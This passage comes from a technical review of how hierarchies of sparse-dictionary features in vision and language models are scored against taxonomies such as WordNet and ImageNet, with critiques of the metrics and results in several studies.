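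F1 also favours broad categories. A feature that fires on all eight classes contains no information about animals, but its precision of 5/8 and recall of 1 on "animal" give it an F1 of 0.77. The feature that fires on corgi, poodle and robin gets only 0.75. Researchers therefore need to compare a node's F1 with that of an uninformative feature on the same node.

### Average ancestor depth

Pach and colleagues score a feature by pairs of images instead of by the whole set. They take its 16 most strongly activating images, find the lowest common ancestor of each pair in the species tree and average the depths of those ancestors. For n images x₁ to xₙ, this gives:

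average depth = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ depth(LCA(xᵢ, xⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

With 16 images there are 120 pairs. Kingdoms are at depth 1 and phyla at depth 2, so Pach and colleagues interpret an average depth of 2 to mean that a feature's images come from several classes of the same phylum. A larger average means a more specific feature.

One outlier has less effect here because it appears in only 15 of the 120 pairs. In the small taxonomy, "entity" is at depth 0, "animal" at 1, "dog" at 2 and each breed at 3. The lowest common ancestor of two photographs of the same breed is that breed.

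| The 16 images | Average depth |
|---|---|
| 6 corgis, 5 poodles, 5 beagles | 2.29 |
| 5 corgis, 5 poodles, 5 beagles, 1 fire engine | 2.00 |
| 8 corgis, 8 robins | 1.93 |

The fire engine lowers the average only from 2.29 to 2.00. A feature that fires on corgis and robins gets almost the same score, although the narrowest category in the taxonomy that contains both is "animal". An average close to 2 can therefore come from either a slightly flawed dog feature or a mixture of two specific things. The average also rises when many of the images show the same species, so it depends on how many photographs of each species the dataset contains. The average is better suited to comparing groups of features than to naming any one of them, and Pach and colleagues use it mainly to compare the levels of their nested dictionary.

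### Scoring the links

Features that match nodes well may not form a good hierarchy. To test the hierarchy, researchers need to compare the links between features with the links between the matching nodes.

Comparing a feature hierarchy with a taxonomy requires mapping features to nodes, which is harder when a dictionary contains near-duplicate features, as many do. Grandien and colleagues measured the overlap between sibling features with the Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. In one dictionary for CLIP, about 1,700 features had an overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling. Features that overlap this much may well map to the same synset. If a parent and child feature map to the same synset, no WordNet link can match the link between them, because a synset isn't its own hypernym. Researchers have to either merge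 such features or count the link as an error, and both choices affect the score.

The scores themselves come from research on extracting taxonomies from text. Let E be the set of parent-child links in the feature hierarchy and E′ the set in the reference:

edge precision = |E ∩ E′| / |E|

edge recall = |E ∩ E′| / |E′|

Edge F1 combines precision and recall with the formula above. *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Taxonomy Induction* (2018) reports it alongside ancestor F1, which applies the same formulas to every pair in which one concept is anywhere above the other. *Who Should Go First?* (2021), a paper on expanding taxonomies, describes calculating ancestor F1 by linking every concept directly to all of its ancestors in both hierarchies and then comparing the links. Both scores remain standard, and *BoostTaxo* (2026) uses them with WordNet as one of its benchmarks.

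The small taxonomy has 12 parent-child links and 27 ancestor pairs. Suppose one feature hierarchy reproduces it but lacks an animal feature, so dog and bird are directly below entity, and another has every feature but puts dog under vehicle.

| Feature hierarchy | Edge precision | Edge recall | Edge F1 | Ancestor precision | Ancestor recall | Ancestor F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without "animal" | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
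| "Dog" under "vehicle" | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The hierarchy that treats dogs as vehicles has a much better edge F1, because it has only one wrong link. The hierarchy without "animal" contains no false statements, but it is missing three of the reference's links and has two that the reference lacks. *SPARROW* (2026), which evaluates taxonomies with both scores, argues that ancestor F1 reveals errors of global position that edge F1 cannot detect. The example partly supports this. Putting dogs under vehicles lowers ancestor F1 more than edge F1, since the three breeds move with them, but that hierarchy still has the slightly higher ancestor F1. Only ancestor precision clearly favors the hierarchy without "animal", so it is worth reporting precision and recall separately.

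*SPARROW* also reports node F1, which measures whether the concepts are present. The hierarchy without "animal" scores 0.96, and the other scores 1 because it has every concept and only one is in the wrong position.

Link scores can also penalise a hierarchy for correctly giving a concept more than one parent. If researchers turn WordNet into a tree by keeping "strip of cloth" as the parent of "ribbon" and dropping "adornment", a feature graph with both parents will have a precision of 1/2 on "ribbon". A feature graph with only the adornment link will have a precision of 0, even though the full WordNet contains that link. If the reference instead keeps both parents but the dictionary's design allows only one, the dictionary can recover at most half of the links above "ribbon".

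*280 Birds with One Stone* (2017), which builds taxonomies from Wikipedia in many languages, uses a more tolerant version of recall, in which a concept counts if at least one of its proposed hypernyms is correct. Precision is the share of a concept's proposed hypernyms that are correct, averaged over concepts. This solves the problem when a dictionary gives each feature one parent, but not when the reference has dropped a parent. For feature hierarchies, it is better to keep all of WordNet's parents and use the tolerant version of recall.

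Researchers first have to decide which features to link, which involves another threshold. When Grandien and colleagues varied their 90% threshold for co-activation, the graphs shrank noticeably at very high values, though the ranking of the dictionary methods stayed mostly the same. Replacing the co-activation rule with a measure of similarity between activation strengths had a larger effect on the matching pursuit dictionary, whose graph for CLIP went from empty to about 500 features.

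People can also judge a random sample of links. *Why we have switched from building full-fledged taxonomies* (2017) argues that this is laborious, hard to replicate for taxonomies with different concepts, and a poor guide to the quality of the whole taxonomy. In the example of dogs under vehicles, a judge who sampled a few of the 12 links would probably find nothing wrong.

### Scoring links without a taxonomy

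Some scores test whether a parent is more general than its child without consulting WordNet. Pach and colleagues developed a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's images are to one another according to a separate image model. It uses all the images and weights each pair by how strongly the feature fires on both. In the version that Grandien and colleagues use, the score is

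s = Σ aᵢaⱼ sim(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σ aᵢaⱼ

where aᵢ is the feature's activation on image i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and eᵢ is the image model's representation of that image. A narrow feature should have a high score. To check the score against human judgment, Pach and colleagues asked 71 people a total of 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more focused on the same thing. People agreed with the score 79% of the time, and more often when the two sets had very different scores.

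Grandien and colleagues treat a link as correctly ordered if the child is more monosemantic than its parent. They tested this rule on the ImageNet hierarchy itself, using class membership in place of feature activations, and about 94% of the links passed. The rule works well overall, but some human-drawn links fail it, so a feature hierarchy shouldn't be expected to reach 100%.

A score of this kind avoids WordNet's defects but depends instead on the image model's measure of similarity. If that model rates all red things as similar, a feature for red objects will look narrow. The rule also compares only the breadth of the two features, not their subjects, so a link from "animal" to "taxi" could easily pass.

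### Comparing distances across the whole hierarchy

Researchers can also skip the step of matching links and ask whether concepts that are close together in WordNet have similar representations in the model. The usual measure of closeness in WordNet is path similarity, which for two synsets separated by a shortest path of d links is

path similarity = 1 / (1 + d)

In the small taxonomy, corgi and poodle are two links apart, so their similarity is 1/3. Corgi and robin are four links apart and have a similarity of 1/5, while corgi and fire engine are five links apart and have a similarity of 1/6.

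Qin and colleagues compared these values with the similarity between language models' vectors for the same concepts. They calculated both for every pair and then took the Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of two lists of numbers. A correlation of 1 means that both lists put the pairs in the same order. To see how much the result depended on the choice of concepts, they repeated the calculation on 100 random subsets, each with 100 concepts (4,950 pairs), and reported the mean and standard deviation.

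The word vectors were the ones a model uses to score possible next words, after a transformation intended to make similarity reflect hierarchy. The method works equally well for a sparse dictionary once each concept has a matching feature, using the similarity between decoder directions instead of word vectors.

Spearman correlation uses only rank order, so any measure that falls as d increases would give the same result as path similarity. Counting links still ignores how broad the categories are. Animal and vehicle are two links apart in the small taxonomy, just like corgi and poodle, so both pairs get the same path similarity.

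Path length also has no direction. Redrawing the small taxonomy with "corgi" at the top wouldn't change the number of links between any two concepts. A high correlation therefore shows that the model groups related concepts together, but not which of them it represents as more general. This is a serious limitation for a study of hierarchy, since clusters with no parents or children could also produce a high correlation.

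Cophenetic correlation uses the depth at which concepts meet instead of the distance between them. Statisticians developed it to check how well a tree produced by clustering preserves the original dissimilarities between the items. The formula is the ordinary correlation coefficient, taken over all pairs i < j:

c = Σ (xᵢⱼ − x̄)(tᵢⱼ − t̄) / √(Σ (xᵢⱼ − x̄)² × Σ (tᵢⱼ − t̄)²)

In the original version of the score, xᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity between two items and tᵢⱼ is the height in the tree at which their branches join. For feature graphs, Grandien and colleagues instead used the similarity between the two features' typical images as xᵢⱼ and the depth of their lowest common ancestor as tᵢⱼ. Most of their graphs had only two levels, so two features either shared a parent or had only an artificial root in common. For those graphs, the score measured little more than whether features with the same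 parent were more similar than features with different parents.

Their version compares the feature graph with an image model's similarities, so it does not measure agreement with a human taxonomy. To measure that agreement, researchers would match features to synsets and take tᵢⱼ from WordNet. Corgi and poodle would then have a value of 2, the depth of "dog", and an animal and a vehicle would have a value of 0, which fixes one problem with path similarity. But fire engine and taxi would have a value of only 1, because the taxonomy has no level between "vehicle" and its classes. With this uneven depth, the formula would penalize the model if taxis and fire engines were as similar as two breeds of dog.

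Work on taxonomy extraction also uses the cumulative Fowlkes–Mallows index, which cuts two hierarchies at each level and compares the resulting groups. *Unsupervised Sense-Aware Hypernymy Extraction* (2018) describes it as common but too slow for graphs with hundreds of thousands of nodes. Feature graphs are usually smaller, so speed shouldn't be a problem. However, the index assumes that a level means the same thing in both hierarchies, which is doubtful when one has two levels and the other has twenty.

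### Assigning words to senses

With text, all of these scores depend on assigning each word to the right synset. The word "crane", for example, can mean a bird or a machine. If one occurrence of the bird is labeled as the machine, a feature that fires only on birds will appear to fire on a machine as well. Its lowest common ancestor then moves up to a synset general enough to cover both, even though the error is in the label.

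Researchers can choose one sense per word by hand, as Qin and colleagues did. This works for vectors that represent a word without its context, though such a vector may blend several senses. It works less well for a dictionary trained on running text, where each occurrence of a word has its own activation and may have a different meaning. Software can assign a sense to each occurrence, but its mistakes affect the score. A study that uses such software should check a sample of the labels by hand and report the error rate.

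*Unsupervised Sense-Aware Hypernymy Extraction* uses a more lenient rule, which counts a pair of words as correct if any sense of the first lies below any sense of the second in the reference. According to the paper, this can overstate the number of correct pairs when the two words are far apart in the taxonomy. Applied to features, the rule would accept a link from a container feature to a feature for legal cases, because "case" can also mean a carton. The paper also excludes words that are missing from the reference. The same policy would remove every feature without a synset from a feature hierarchy, including any for groupings that English has no word for.

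Some methods reduce the problem by labeling whole texts instead of single words, because a longer text usually makes the intended sense clear. Peng and colleagues use embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector, so a label such as a species or a place can apply to the text. The disadvantage is that the features then describe what a text is about, which may differ from how a language model represents each word in the text.

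Zhang and colleagues score whole families of words. They derive a direction for each family from the model's activations and compare it with the dictionary's decoder directions. For a family F with K children, they calculate

gap(F) = s_parent(F) − (1/K) Σ s_child,j(F)

where each s is a similarity score for the parent or for one child. A large gap means that the dictionary represents the family's shared direction better than it represents the individual children. Averaging over a family makes the score less sensitive to any one ambiguous word. It doesn't remove the ambiguity, since the token "apple" may refer to a fruit or a company.

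They originally planned to score individual prompts by their strongest feature, but found that family size dominated the result, with a baseline of 1/K, so they controlled for family size when comparing gaps across families. They chose the details of the score on 50 families and fixed them before testing it on new ones, so they could not adjust the score to improve the final result. The same precaution would help with the other scores, where researchers can often choose among several thresholds, numbers of top inputs and rules for word senses.

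## Results for image models

Olson and colleagues describe their study of DINOv2 as the first to use sparse autoencoders to test a vision model's features against the ImageNet class hierarchy. They found only a small number of features that exactly match whole ImageNet categories.

### ImageNet categories in DINOv2

DINOv2 splits a picture into patches and adds one extra vector, the class token, which gathers information about the whole picture across the layers. Olson and colleagues trained their dictionaries on this vector, and at each layer they also trained a simple classifier to predict the ImageNet class from it. In the early layers the classifier failed, while the dictionary reconstructed the vector easily with very few active features. The class token evidently held almost no information about the picture at that stage, so there was nothing to arrange in a hierarchy.

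In later layers, the classifier improved and the vector became harder to rebuild. The researchers plotted the coverage and height of the features at layers 24, 28, 32 and 36, using ImageNet's validation photographs. At layer 24, most features fired either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. More features had high coverage in later layers, and at layer 36, 90 features fired on more than one class and had a coverage of 1. Their categories included sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships.

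These 90 features make up 0.7% of the dictionary. Olson and colleagues don't report how many would reach full coverage by chance, but a rough calculation suggests very few. If all 12,288 features fired on two classes picked at random, about 12 at most would reach full coverage, because a tree with 1,000 classes can have at most 500 categories of exactly two classes, and there are 499,500 possible pairs. The number would be far lower if the features fired on larger sets of classes. The ImageNet hierarchy isn't quite a tree, but that wouldn't change the figure much.

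Luck is therefore a poor explanation. Visual similarity is a better one, because WordNet usually puts things that look alike, such as whales, close together. A feature for a particular shape could fill a small category even if the model had no general concept of that category. Whales and warships also share a background, the sea. The researchers made heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to the whale feature's activation. These highlighted the animals, which is evidence against the background explanation for that feature. To account for similarity in general, the researchers would need to group the classes by appearance alone and count how many of those groups fill a WordNet category.

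The study also leaves out how many ImageNet categories have no matching feature and how often several of the 90 features match the same category.

A feature can't match "whale" until the class token carries enough information to tell whales from other animals. The increase in matches in later layers may therefore reflect the growing amount of information in the class token, which the classifier also picked up, rather than a change in how the model organises it. The discussion section says that the early layers align more strongly with the taxonomy, which contradicts the results. This is probably a slip, since the introduction places the hierarchy in the later layers.

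### Species ranks in a nested dictionary

Individual features can match categories without forming a hierarchy. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* scores each level of its nested dictionary against the iNaturalist species tree. The table gives the average depth of the lowest common ancestor of a feature's top 16 images in that tree, and the average monosemanticity score.

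| Level | Total features | Features added | Average ancestor depth | Average monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 16 | 13 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 69 | 53 | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 359 | 290 | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1,536 | 1,177 | 4.06 | 0.24 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that depth correlates with level, which suggests that the dictionary's hierarchy can align with a human one. The rank correlation between the two is 0.9, but it is calculated from only five averages. Of the 120 possible orderings of five numbers, 5 give a correlation at least that high, so a random order would do so about 4% of the time.

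The top level is the least reliable because it has only three features. If one feature's images came from one family instead of one class, the average would rise by about 0.67, which is more than the gap between the first two levels. Without a standard deviation, we can't tell whether the drop from 3.33 to 2.92 is meaningful. The average rises by only 0.01 from level 2 to level 3. The remaining difference is about one rank, between the 13 features added at level 1 and the 1,177 added at level 4.

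The depths also don't match the ranks that supplied the group sizes. The images of the top features meet between class and order, and those of the bottom features meet at about order. If each level had learned its own rank, a feature at level 0 would cover a kingdom and its images would often meet at a depth of 1 or 2, while the images of a feature at level 4 would meet at a depth of 5 or more. The top features may look too narrow partly because the 16 strongest images of a broad feature can all be alike. This doesn't explain the result for the bottom features, many of which must cross family boundaries.

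The monosemanticity scores are better evidence, since they use every image, not just the top 16. They rise at every level, from 0.06 to 0.24. However, they don't involve the species tree, and they show only that later features are narrower, which the nested loss encourages anyway. The lowest score at the last level is −0.05, so some of the supposedly most specific features fire on images that have nothing in common.

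Pach and colleagues trained one dictionary with group sizes taken from the taxonomy. Training others with unrelated group sizes would show whether the match with the taxonomy depends on that choice.

### Scoring hierarchies without labels

Grandien and colleagues instead listed requirements that any hierarchy from general to specific should meet, whatever its categories, and turned them into seven scores that don't need a human taxonomy.

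| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | How similar a feature's images are |
| Abstractness | The share of links in which the child is more monosemantic than the parent |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the typical images of a parent's children are |
| Activation implication | How often the parent fires when the child does |
| Activation dominance | When both fire, how often the parent is at least as strong as the child |
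| Refinement frequency | How often at least one child fires when the parent does |
| Conditional correlation | Whether a parent tends to fire more strongly when its strongest child does |

Scores like these are only useful if a hierarchy that people accept scores well. The researchers therefore applied three of them to the ImageNet class hierarchy, using up to 1,000 photographs per class and class membership in place of feature activations. The abstractness score was 0.94, compared with the 0.5 that a random ordering of parents and children would give.

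A correct link can fail the test when one child is much more varied than its siblings, which may account for some of the 6% of links that failed. Suppose a category has two equally large subclasses, and the average similarity between images is 0.9 within the first, 0.5 within the second and 0.5 between the two. A quarter of the image pairs in the category are within the first subclass, a quarter are within the second and half are between the two, so the category's monosemanticity score is 0.9/4 + 0.5/4 + 0.5/2 = 0.6. The first subclass scores higher than its parent and passes, but the second scores lower and fails, although its place in the taxonomy is correct.

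ImageNet scored 0.86 for sibling similarity, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated ImageNet classes are. In dictionaries trained on CLIP, even unrelated features usually had a similarity of around 0.6. ImageNet also can't be used to validate the four scores based on co-activation. Every photo of a corgi is by definition a photo of a dog, so activation implication, activation dominance and refinement frequency would all be perfect, and conditional correlation would be undefined because membership doesn't vary in strength.

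A more serious problem is that many dictionary features are incoherent, unlike the ImageNet categories. A feature that fires on random images has a low monosemanticity score, just as a very general feature does, so a link from a noisy parent to a clear child will count as correctly ordered. Grandien and colleagues treat monosemanticity as a proxy for specificity and advise against trusting the structural scores unless the individual features are sound. The ImageNet check supports the score for coherent categories but doesn't test it on noisy features.

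### Shallow graphs and an imposed tree

Grandien and colleagues used captioned web images to train six types of dictionary: an ordinary TopK dictionary, one with nested sizes, one with nested sparsity levels, one that penalises activation more heavily in larger groups of features, a matching pursuit dictionary, and the imposed tree of Muchane and colleagues. The representations came from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, a multimodal model from Google. They used one vector per image patch for Gemma and one per image for CLIP and DINOv2. They scored each graph on images not used to build it.

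Most graphs were shallow. In the table, level 1 features have no parent, level 2 features are children of level 1 features, and the level 3 columns include all deeper features. The matching pursuit dictionary produced no graph for either model.

| Dictionary | Features in CLIP graph | At level 3 or deeper | Features in DINOv2 graph | At level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 (4%) | 833 | 102 (12%) |
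| Penalised groups | 974 | 3 | 465 | 1 |
| Nested sizes | 1,012 | 2 | 428 | 0 |
| Nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,147 (34%) | 1,976 | 315 (16%) |
| Imposed tree | 6,137 | 0 | 6,137 | 0 |

The dictionary with nested sparsity levels has by far the deepest graph for CLIP. During training it must reconstruct the input from its 64 strongest features, then from its 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144. The levels that allow more features let a general feature stay active alongside its specific ones, which is probably why they fire together more often. Grandien and colleagues describe this dictionary as the only method that produces more than two levels. That is a fair summary for CLIP but less so for DINOv2, where 12% of the ordinary TopK dictionary's features were at level 3 or deeper, close to the 16% for nested sparsity levels.

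The deeper levels may not represent finer categories. In the CLIP graph for nested sparsity levels, features at level 2 were clearly more specific than those at level 1, but specificity changed little below that. The average overlap between a feature and its closest sibling was 0.07 at level 1 and between 0.46 and 0.49 at the next three levels. Many features at those three levels may be near-copies of each other, which can create false depth. If one feature fires on 1,000 images and another fires on 850 of them, the co-activation rule makes the second a child of the first, even if both represent the same thing. Parents at the deeper levels also fired together with a child much more often than parents at the top did, as would be expected from near-copies.

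The graph from the ordinary TopK dictionary scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity, even though its training does not encourage a hierarchy. The graph from the dictionary with nested sizes did not score well. Its features were about as monosemantic as randomly paired images, and its abstractness was close to chance. Pach and colleagues also used a nested dictionary, but the two results are compatible. Later features in a nested dictionary can be narrower on average even if the linked pairs are not in the right order, particularly if the features that fire together are mostly general. A trend across levels is therefore weak evidence about the links.

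The imposed tree's abstractness score was close to 0, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the children were almost always less specific than their parents. One parent fired on kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection with them, and the images that activated one of the children had no common subject. Grandien and colleagues attribute the score to child features that don't represent coherent concepts, not to the tree itself.

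The abstractness score rates incoherent features as general, so turning this tree upside down would raise its score from nearly 0 to nearly 1 without making it any more meaningful. The low score still reflects a real problem with what the children represent, since the features below a kitchen feature should represent things more specific than kitchens. The imposed tree did well on refinement frequency and activation implication, but it was designed to.

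This result doesn't settle whether imposed trees can work, because Muchane and colleagues developed their architecture for language models, and a different training setup might produce better child features from images. It does show that good reconstruction doesn't indicate a good hierarchy. On CLIP, the imposed tree left 11.5% of the variance in the representations unexplained, almost the same as the 11.0% for the ordinary dictionary. Matching pursuit left only 6.1% unexplained, but when the researchers built a graph for it using a different similarity measure, only 3% of the links were in the right order.

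The broad pattern was similar for all three models, although DINOv2's graphs were smaller. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the main difficulties come from how researchers train sparse dictionaries, not from the representations. Their evidence supports this for the comparison between dictionary types, but none of the seven scores measures whether the graphs agree with WordNet. A graph's features can be in the right order and fire together properly while grouping things in a way no human taxonomy does.

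The graphs also contain errors that don't show up in the averages. One parent, which an automatic method had named "asheville", fired mainly on birds in flight against the sky, and its children covered the moon, plants and birds. These things appear in similar photographs but have little else in common.

### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues found a milder version of feature absorption, which they call soft absorption. Both features fire, but the parent's activation weakens as the child's grows.

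The dog and corgi directions u and v from the discussion of ordinary absorption show how this can happen. Suppose an image's representation is u + sv, where s is how strongly the image shows corgi-specific features. In a dictionary without absorption, the dog feature would fire at 1 and the corgi feature at s. Suppose instead that the corgi feature has absorbed half of the dog direction, so its direction is 0.5u + v, and the dog feature's encoder has become u − 0.5v. The dog feature then fires at 1 − 0.5s.

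| Strength of the corgi component (s) | Dog feature | Corgi feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

The reconstruction is still perfect, because (1 − 0.5s)u + s(0.5u + v) = u + sv. The total activation is also lower than in the tidy dictionary, so a penalty on activation favours this arrangement. A TopK dictionary has no such penalty, but it has a free slot once the dog feature is too weak to rank among the k strongest.

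A test that only records whether features fire would not detect this. Both features are active up to s = 2, so the pair passes the co-activation rule and the link from dog to corgi enters the graph. But the dog feature is weakest on the images that show corgis most clearly, so the list of images that activate it most strongly would leave out clear corgis. Any comparison with WordNet based on that list would make the feature look narrower than it is.

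The evidence for soft absorption in real dictionaries comes from activation dominance and conditional correlation. Both were low for the ordinary dictionary. In every type of dictionary, many parents had a negative conditional correlation, meaning they fired less strongly when their children fired more strongly. Nested dictionaries reduced ordinary absorption but remained susceptible to soft absorption. The imposed tree was also susceptible, since its design forces the parent to be active but doesn't control how strongly it fires.

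Soft absorption describes a substantial share of the families in a graph, but not all of them. The average conditional correlation was above zero for every type of dictionary, so a typical parent and its children rose together, though only weakly.

A strongly active child feature with a weakly active parent isn't always an error. For example, one graph placed eggs below chickens, but a photograph can clearly show an egg without showing which bird laid it. For this reason, Grandien and colleagues expect a parent to be at least as strong as its child on average, but not in every image. They suggest that a less sparse dictionary with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure. Their comparison doesn't test this directly, because every dictionary had 64 active features per image.

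### Trees built from class embeddings

Schwalbe and colleagues studied the hierarchy implied by a model's representations of known classes, without using a sparse dictionary. They tested 13 vision-language models, including nine versions of CLIP, on the classes in CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object), CIFAR-100 (100 kinds), ImageNet and a set of 200 bird species. For each class, they averaged the model's vectors for its photographs, its text descriptions or both. They then repeatedly merged the two most similar groups until one was left, which produced a binary tree, and named the merged groups using WordNet.

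The hierarchical consistency score measures how well a tree agrees with SUMO, OpenCyc or YAGO. Each group of classes in the tree is matched to the classes' lowest common ancestor in the ontology, and δ is the number of links from the parent group's ancestor down to the child group's. Each link in the tree scores min(1, 2/δ), or 0 if no path exists, and the consistency score is the average over all links. A link that skips one level of the ontology (δ = 2) therefore still scores 1.

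The models' average scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.89 for SUMO and OpenCyc and from 0.77 to 0.79 for YAGO, but the formula can give high scores to meaningless groups. In the small taxonomy of dogs, birds and vehicles from the previous section, a group of corgi and taxi would have "entity" as its ancestor, three links above corgi and two above taxi. Its two links would score 0.67 and 1, averaging 0.83. When the ontology is a tree, a path also always exists, because the parent group contains all of the child group's classes. The paper's own example gives a link from "canine" to "equine" a score of 0, which fits the groups' names better than it fits this formula, so the actual calculation may be stricter.

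With class vectors built from text, the models correctly identified only 4.4% of the bird photographs, yet the trees built from those vectors had an average consistency of 0.98 with SUMO. It is much more likely that a high score is easy to get when all the classes are birds than that models which can barely recognise the species arrange them almost perfectly.

Schwalbe and colleagues report that image encoders are better at telling classes apart, while text encoders produce hierarchies closer to human ones. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, text encoders scored higher on consistency by an average of 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.032. The difference is statistically significant but very small, and it reverses for birds when YAGO is the reference (0.87 for images, 0.82 for text). Text encoders might well be closer to ontologies that people wrote in words, but these results are only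 weak evidence of this.

They also found a trade-off between accuracy and agreement with human ontologies. Across 156 experiments, the correlation between accuracy and consistency was −0.46 for SUMO, −0.30 for YAGO and −0.22 for OpenCyc. The experiments cover every combination of 13 models, four datasets and three kinds of class vector, so these correlations mix easy and hard datasets. Accuracy averaged 87% on CIFAR-10, where consistency with SUMO was about 0.80, and 49% on birds, where it was about 0.98. Differences between datasets could therefore produce much of the correlation, even if a more human hierarchy did not reduce any model's accuracy. The most accurate model on average, a version of SigLIP, also had the highest average consistency with SUMO and YAGO.

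Schwalbe and colleagues also compared the tree from each model's image encoder with the tree from its text encoder, which gives better evidence of whether these trees reflect the models themselves. They measured distance by the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other, scaled from 0 to 1. The average distance was between 0.56 and 0.65, while two random trees with 1,000 classes have a distance of about 0.54. The comparison is approximate because the averages include smaller sets of classes, but a model's two encoders seem to arrange the same classes about as differently as two random trees would.

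The researchers also tested whether a tree predicts how the model classifies images. Starting at the top, they moved at each step to the group closest to the image until they reached a class. The usual method picks the closest class directly. The tree kept 94% of that method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 26% on ImageNet. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the tree is a poor summary of the model's decisions, regardless of how well it agrees with SUMO. One reason may be that merging always produces a binary tree, whether or not the classes form one.

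### People's ratings of the links

Human judges can evaluate a hierarchy that has no ready-made reference. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained a nested dictionary on CLIP, inferred links between its features, and asked people about those links. They found parents with the weighted co-activation rule that Grandien and colleagues adopted, but applied it to individual image patches. They first smoothed CLIP's patch vectors so that similar regions would get similar representations.

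Using patches instead of whole images changes which links appear. Cows often stand in fields, so a cow feature and a field feature tend to fire on the same photographs, and a rule applied to whole images might make one the parent of the other. The two features are much less likely to fire on the same small patch. Grandien and colleagues applied the rule to whole-image vectors for CLIP and DINOv2, which may explain families such as the one with birds, plants and the moon.

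In the user study, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated about 1,000 features, with five people rating each one. They used five-point scales to score how consistent a feature's images were and how closely the feature was related to the ones linked to it (from "not at all related" to "fully related"). Wittenmayer and colleagues conclude that the features are highly consistent and the relations accurate.

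The ratings test whether links make sense to people more directly than any of the automatic scores do, and they cover links that WordNet has no synsets for. But two concepts can be closely related without one being a kind of the other. The method deliberately includes parts among a feature's children, so a turtle feature can have children for leatherback turtles and turtle shells. A rater could reasonably call both links fully related, but a comparison with WordNet's hypernyms would count the shell as an error because it isn't a kind of turtle.

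## Results for language models

Researchers linked sparse attributes to hypernyms before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. A 2018 task in SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, required systems to return the hypernyms of a given word. Gábor Berend, Márton Makrai and Péter Földiák rewrote each word's vector as a sparse combination of learned attributes, much as an SAE does with activations. Their system used pairs of attributes, one from each word, to predict whether the second word was a hypernym of the first. It took first place in several subtasks. Because the system learned from examples of hypernyms, its success showed that the attributes held enough information to recover a human hierarchy, but not that they formed one without those examples.

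Most later work on language models either starts from WordNet and looks for its concepts inside the model, or trains a dictionary that learns a tree and then checks whether the tree makes sense.

### Directions for WordNet concepts

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) estimated a vector for each of more than 900 WordNet concepts in Google's Gemma and Meta's LLaMA-3 families of language models. They also predicted how a general concept's vector should relate to the vectors of the concepts below it.

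The prediction follows from how a language model chooses its next word. The model turns the text so far into a vector x and compares it with a vector g(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The odds of "dog" against "robin" are

exp(x · g(dog) − x · g(robin))

Park and colleagues accept a as the vector for "animal" only if adding it to x makes the next word more likely to be an animal and leaves the relative probability of mammals and birds unchanged. Otherwise a would mix "animal" with something more specific. Adding a multiplies the odds of "dog" against "robin" by exp(a · g(dog) − a · g(robin)). These odds stay the same only if the two dot products are equal, so every animal word must have the same dot product with a.

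The vector m for "mammal" differs from a by whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals, and a has to ignore such differences. This gives

a · (m − a) = 0

The offset from parent to child is at right angles to the parent, but the child is not, because it is the sum of the parent and the offset. In two dimensions, the parent a could be (2, 0) and the child m could be (2, 1), with an offset of (0, 1).

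Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on how the space is scaled. Park and colleagues therefore whiten the word vectors, which means subtracting their average and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. If the context vectors undergo the opposite rescaling, the model's predictions don't change. For each concept, they then take the vocabulary words that belong to it in WordNet and compute the average μ of their vectors and the matrix C that describes how those vectors vary. The estimate is

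v = C⁺μ / ‖C⁺μ‖

concept vector = (v · μ) v

Here C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, a version of the inverse that exists for any matrix. Multiplying by it gives more weight to directions in which the category's words have similar values, which fits the theory that all animal words have the same dot product with a. The second line sets the vector's length. Park and colleagues report that the geometry of the estimated vectors matches WordNet's hierarchy in both families of models.

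### Nonsense categories with the same geometry

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, describes running the same code on five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated objects. These categories produced similar right angles, as did random word vectors from an untrained model. Park and colleagues had described the children of a category as the corners of a geometric shape called a polytope, and the nonsense categories formed polytopes too.

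The critique gives two reasons. First, the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n. That is about 0.02 for the Gemma model's 2,048 dimensions, so almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. Second, whitening pushes the word vectors further towards right angles with one another.

A small example makes the second point concrete. Take six words, a to f, whose vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles. Invent a category "blegg" that contains a, b and c, and a subcategory "lant" that contains only a. If a category's vector is the average of its words, then

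blegg · lant = 1/3

blegg · blegg = 3/9 = 1/3

The two are equal, so the offset from blegg to lant is exactly perpendicular to blegg. (The critique writes the blegg vector as a sum, for which this relation fails, but its argument works with averages.) The same holds for any subset of any set of words. A real model has far more words than dimensions, so the relation would hold only approximately.

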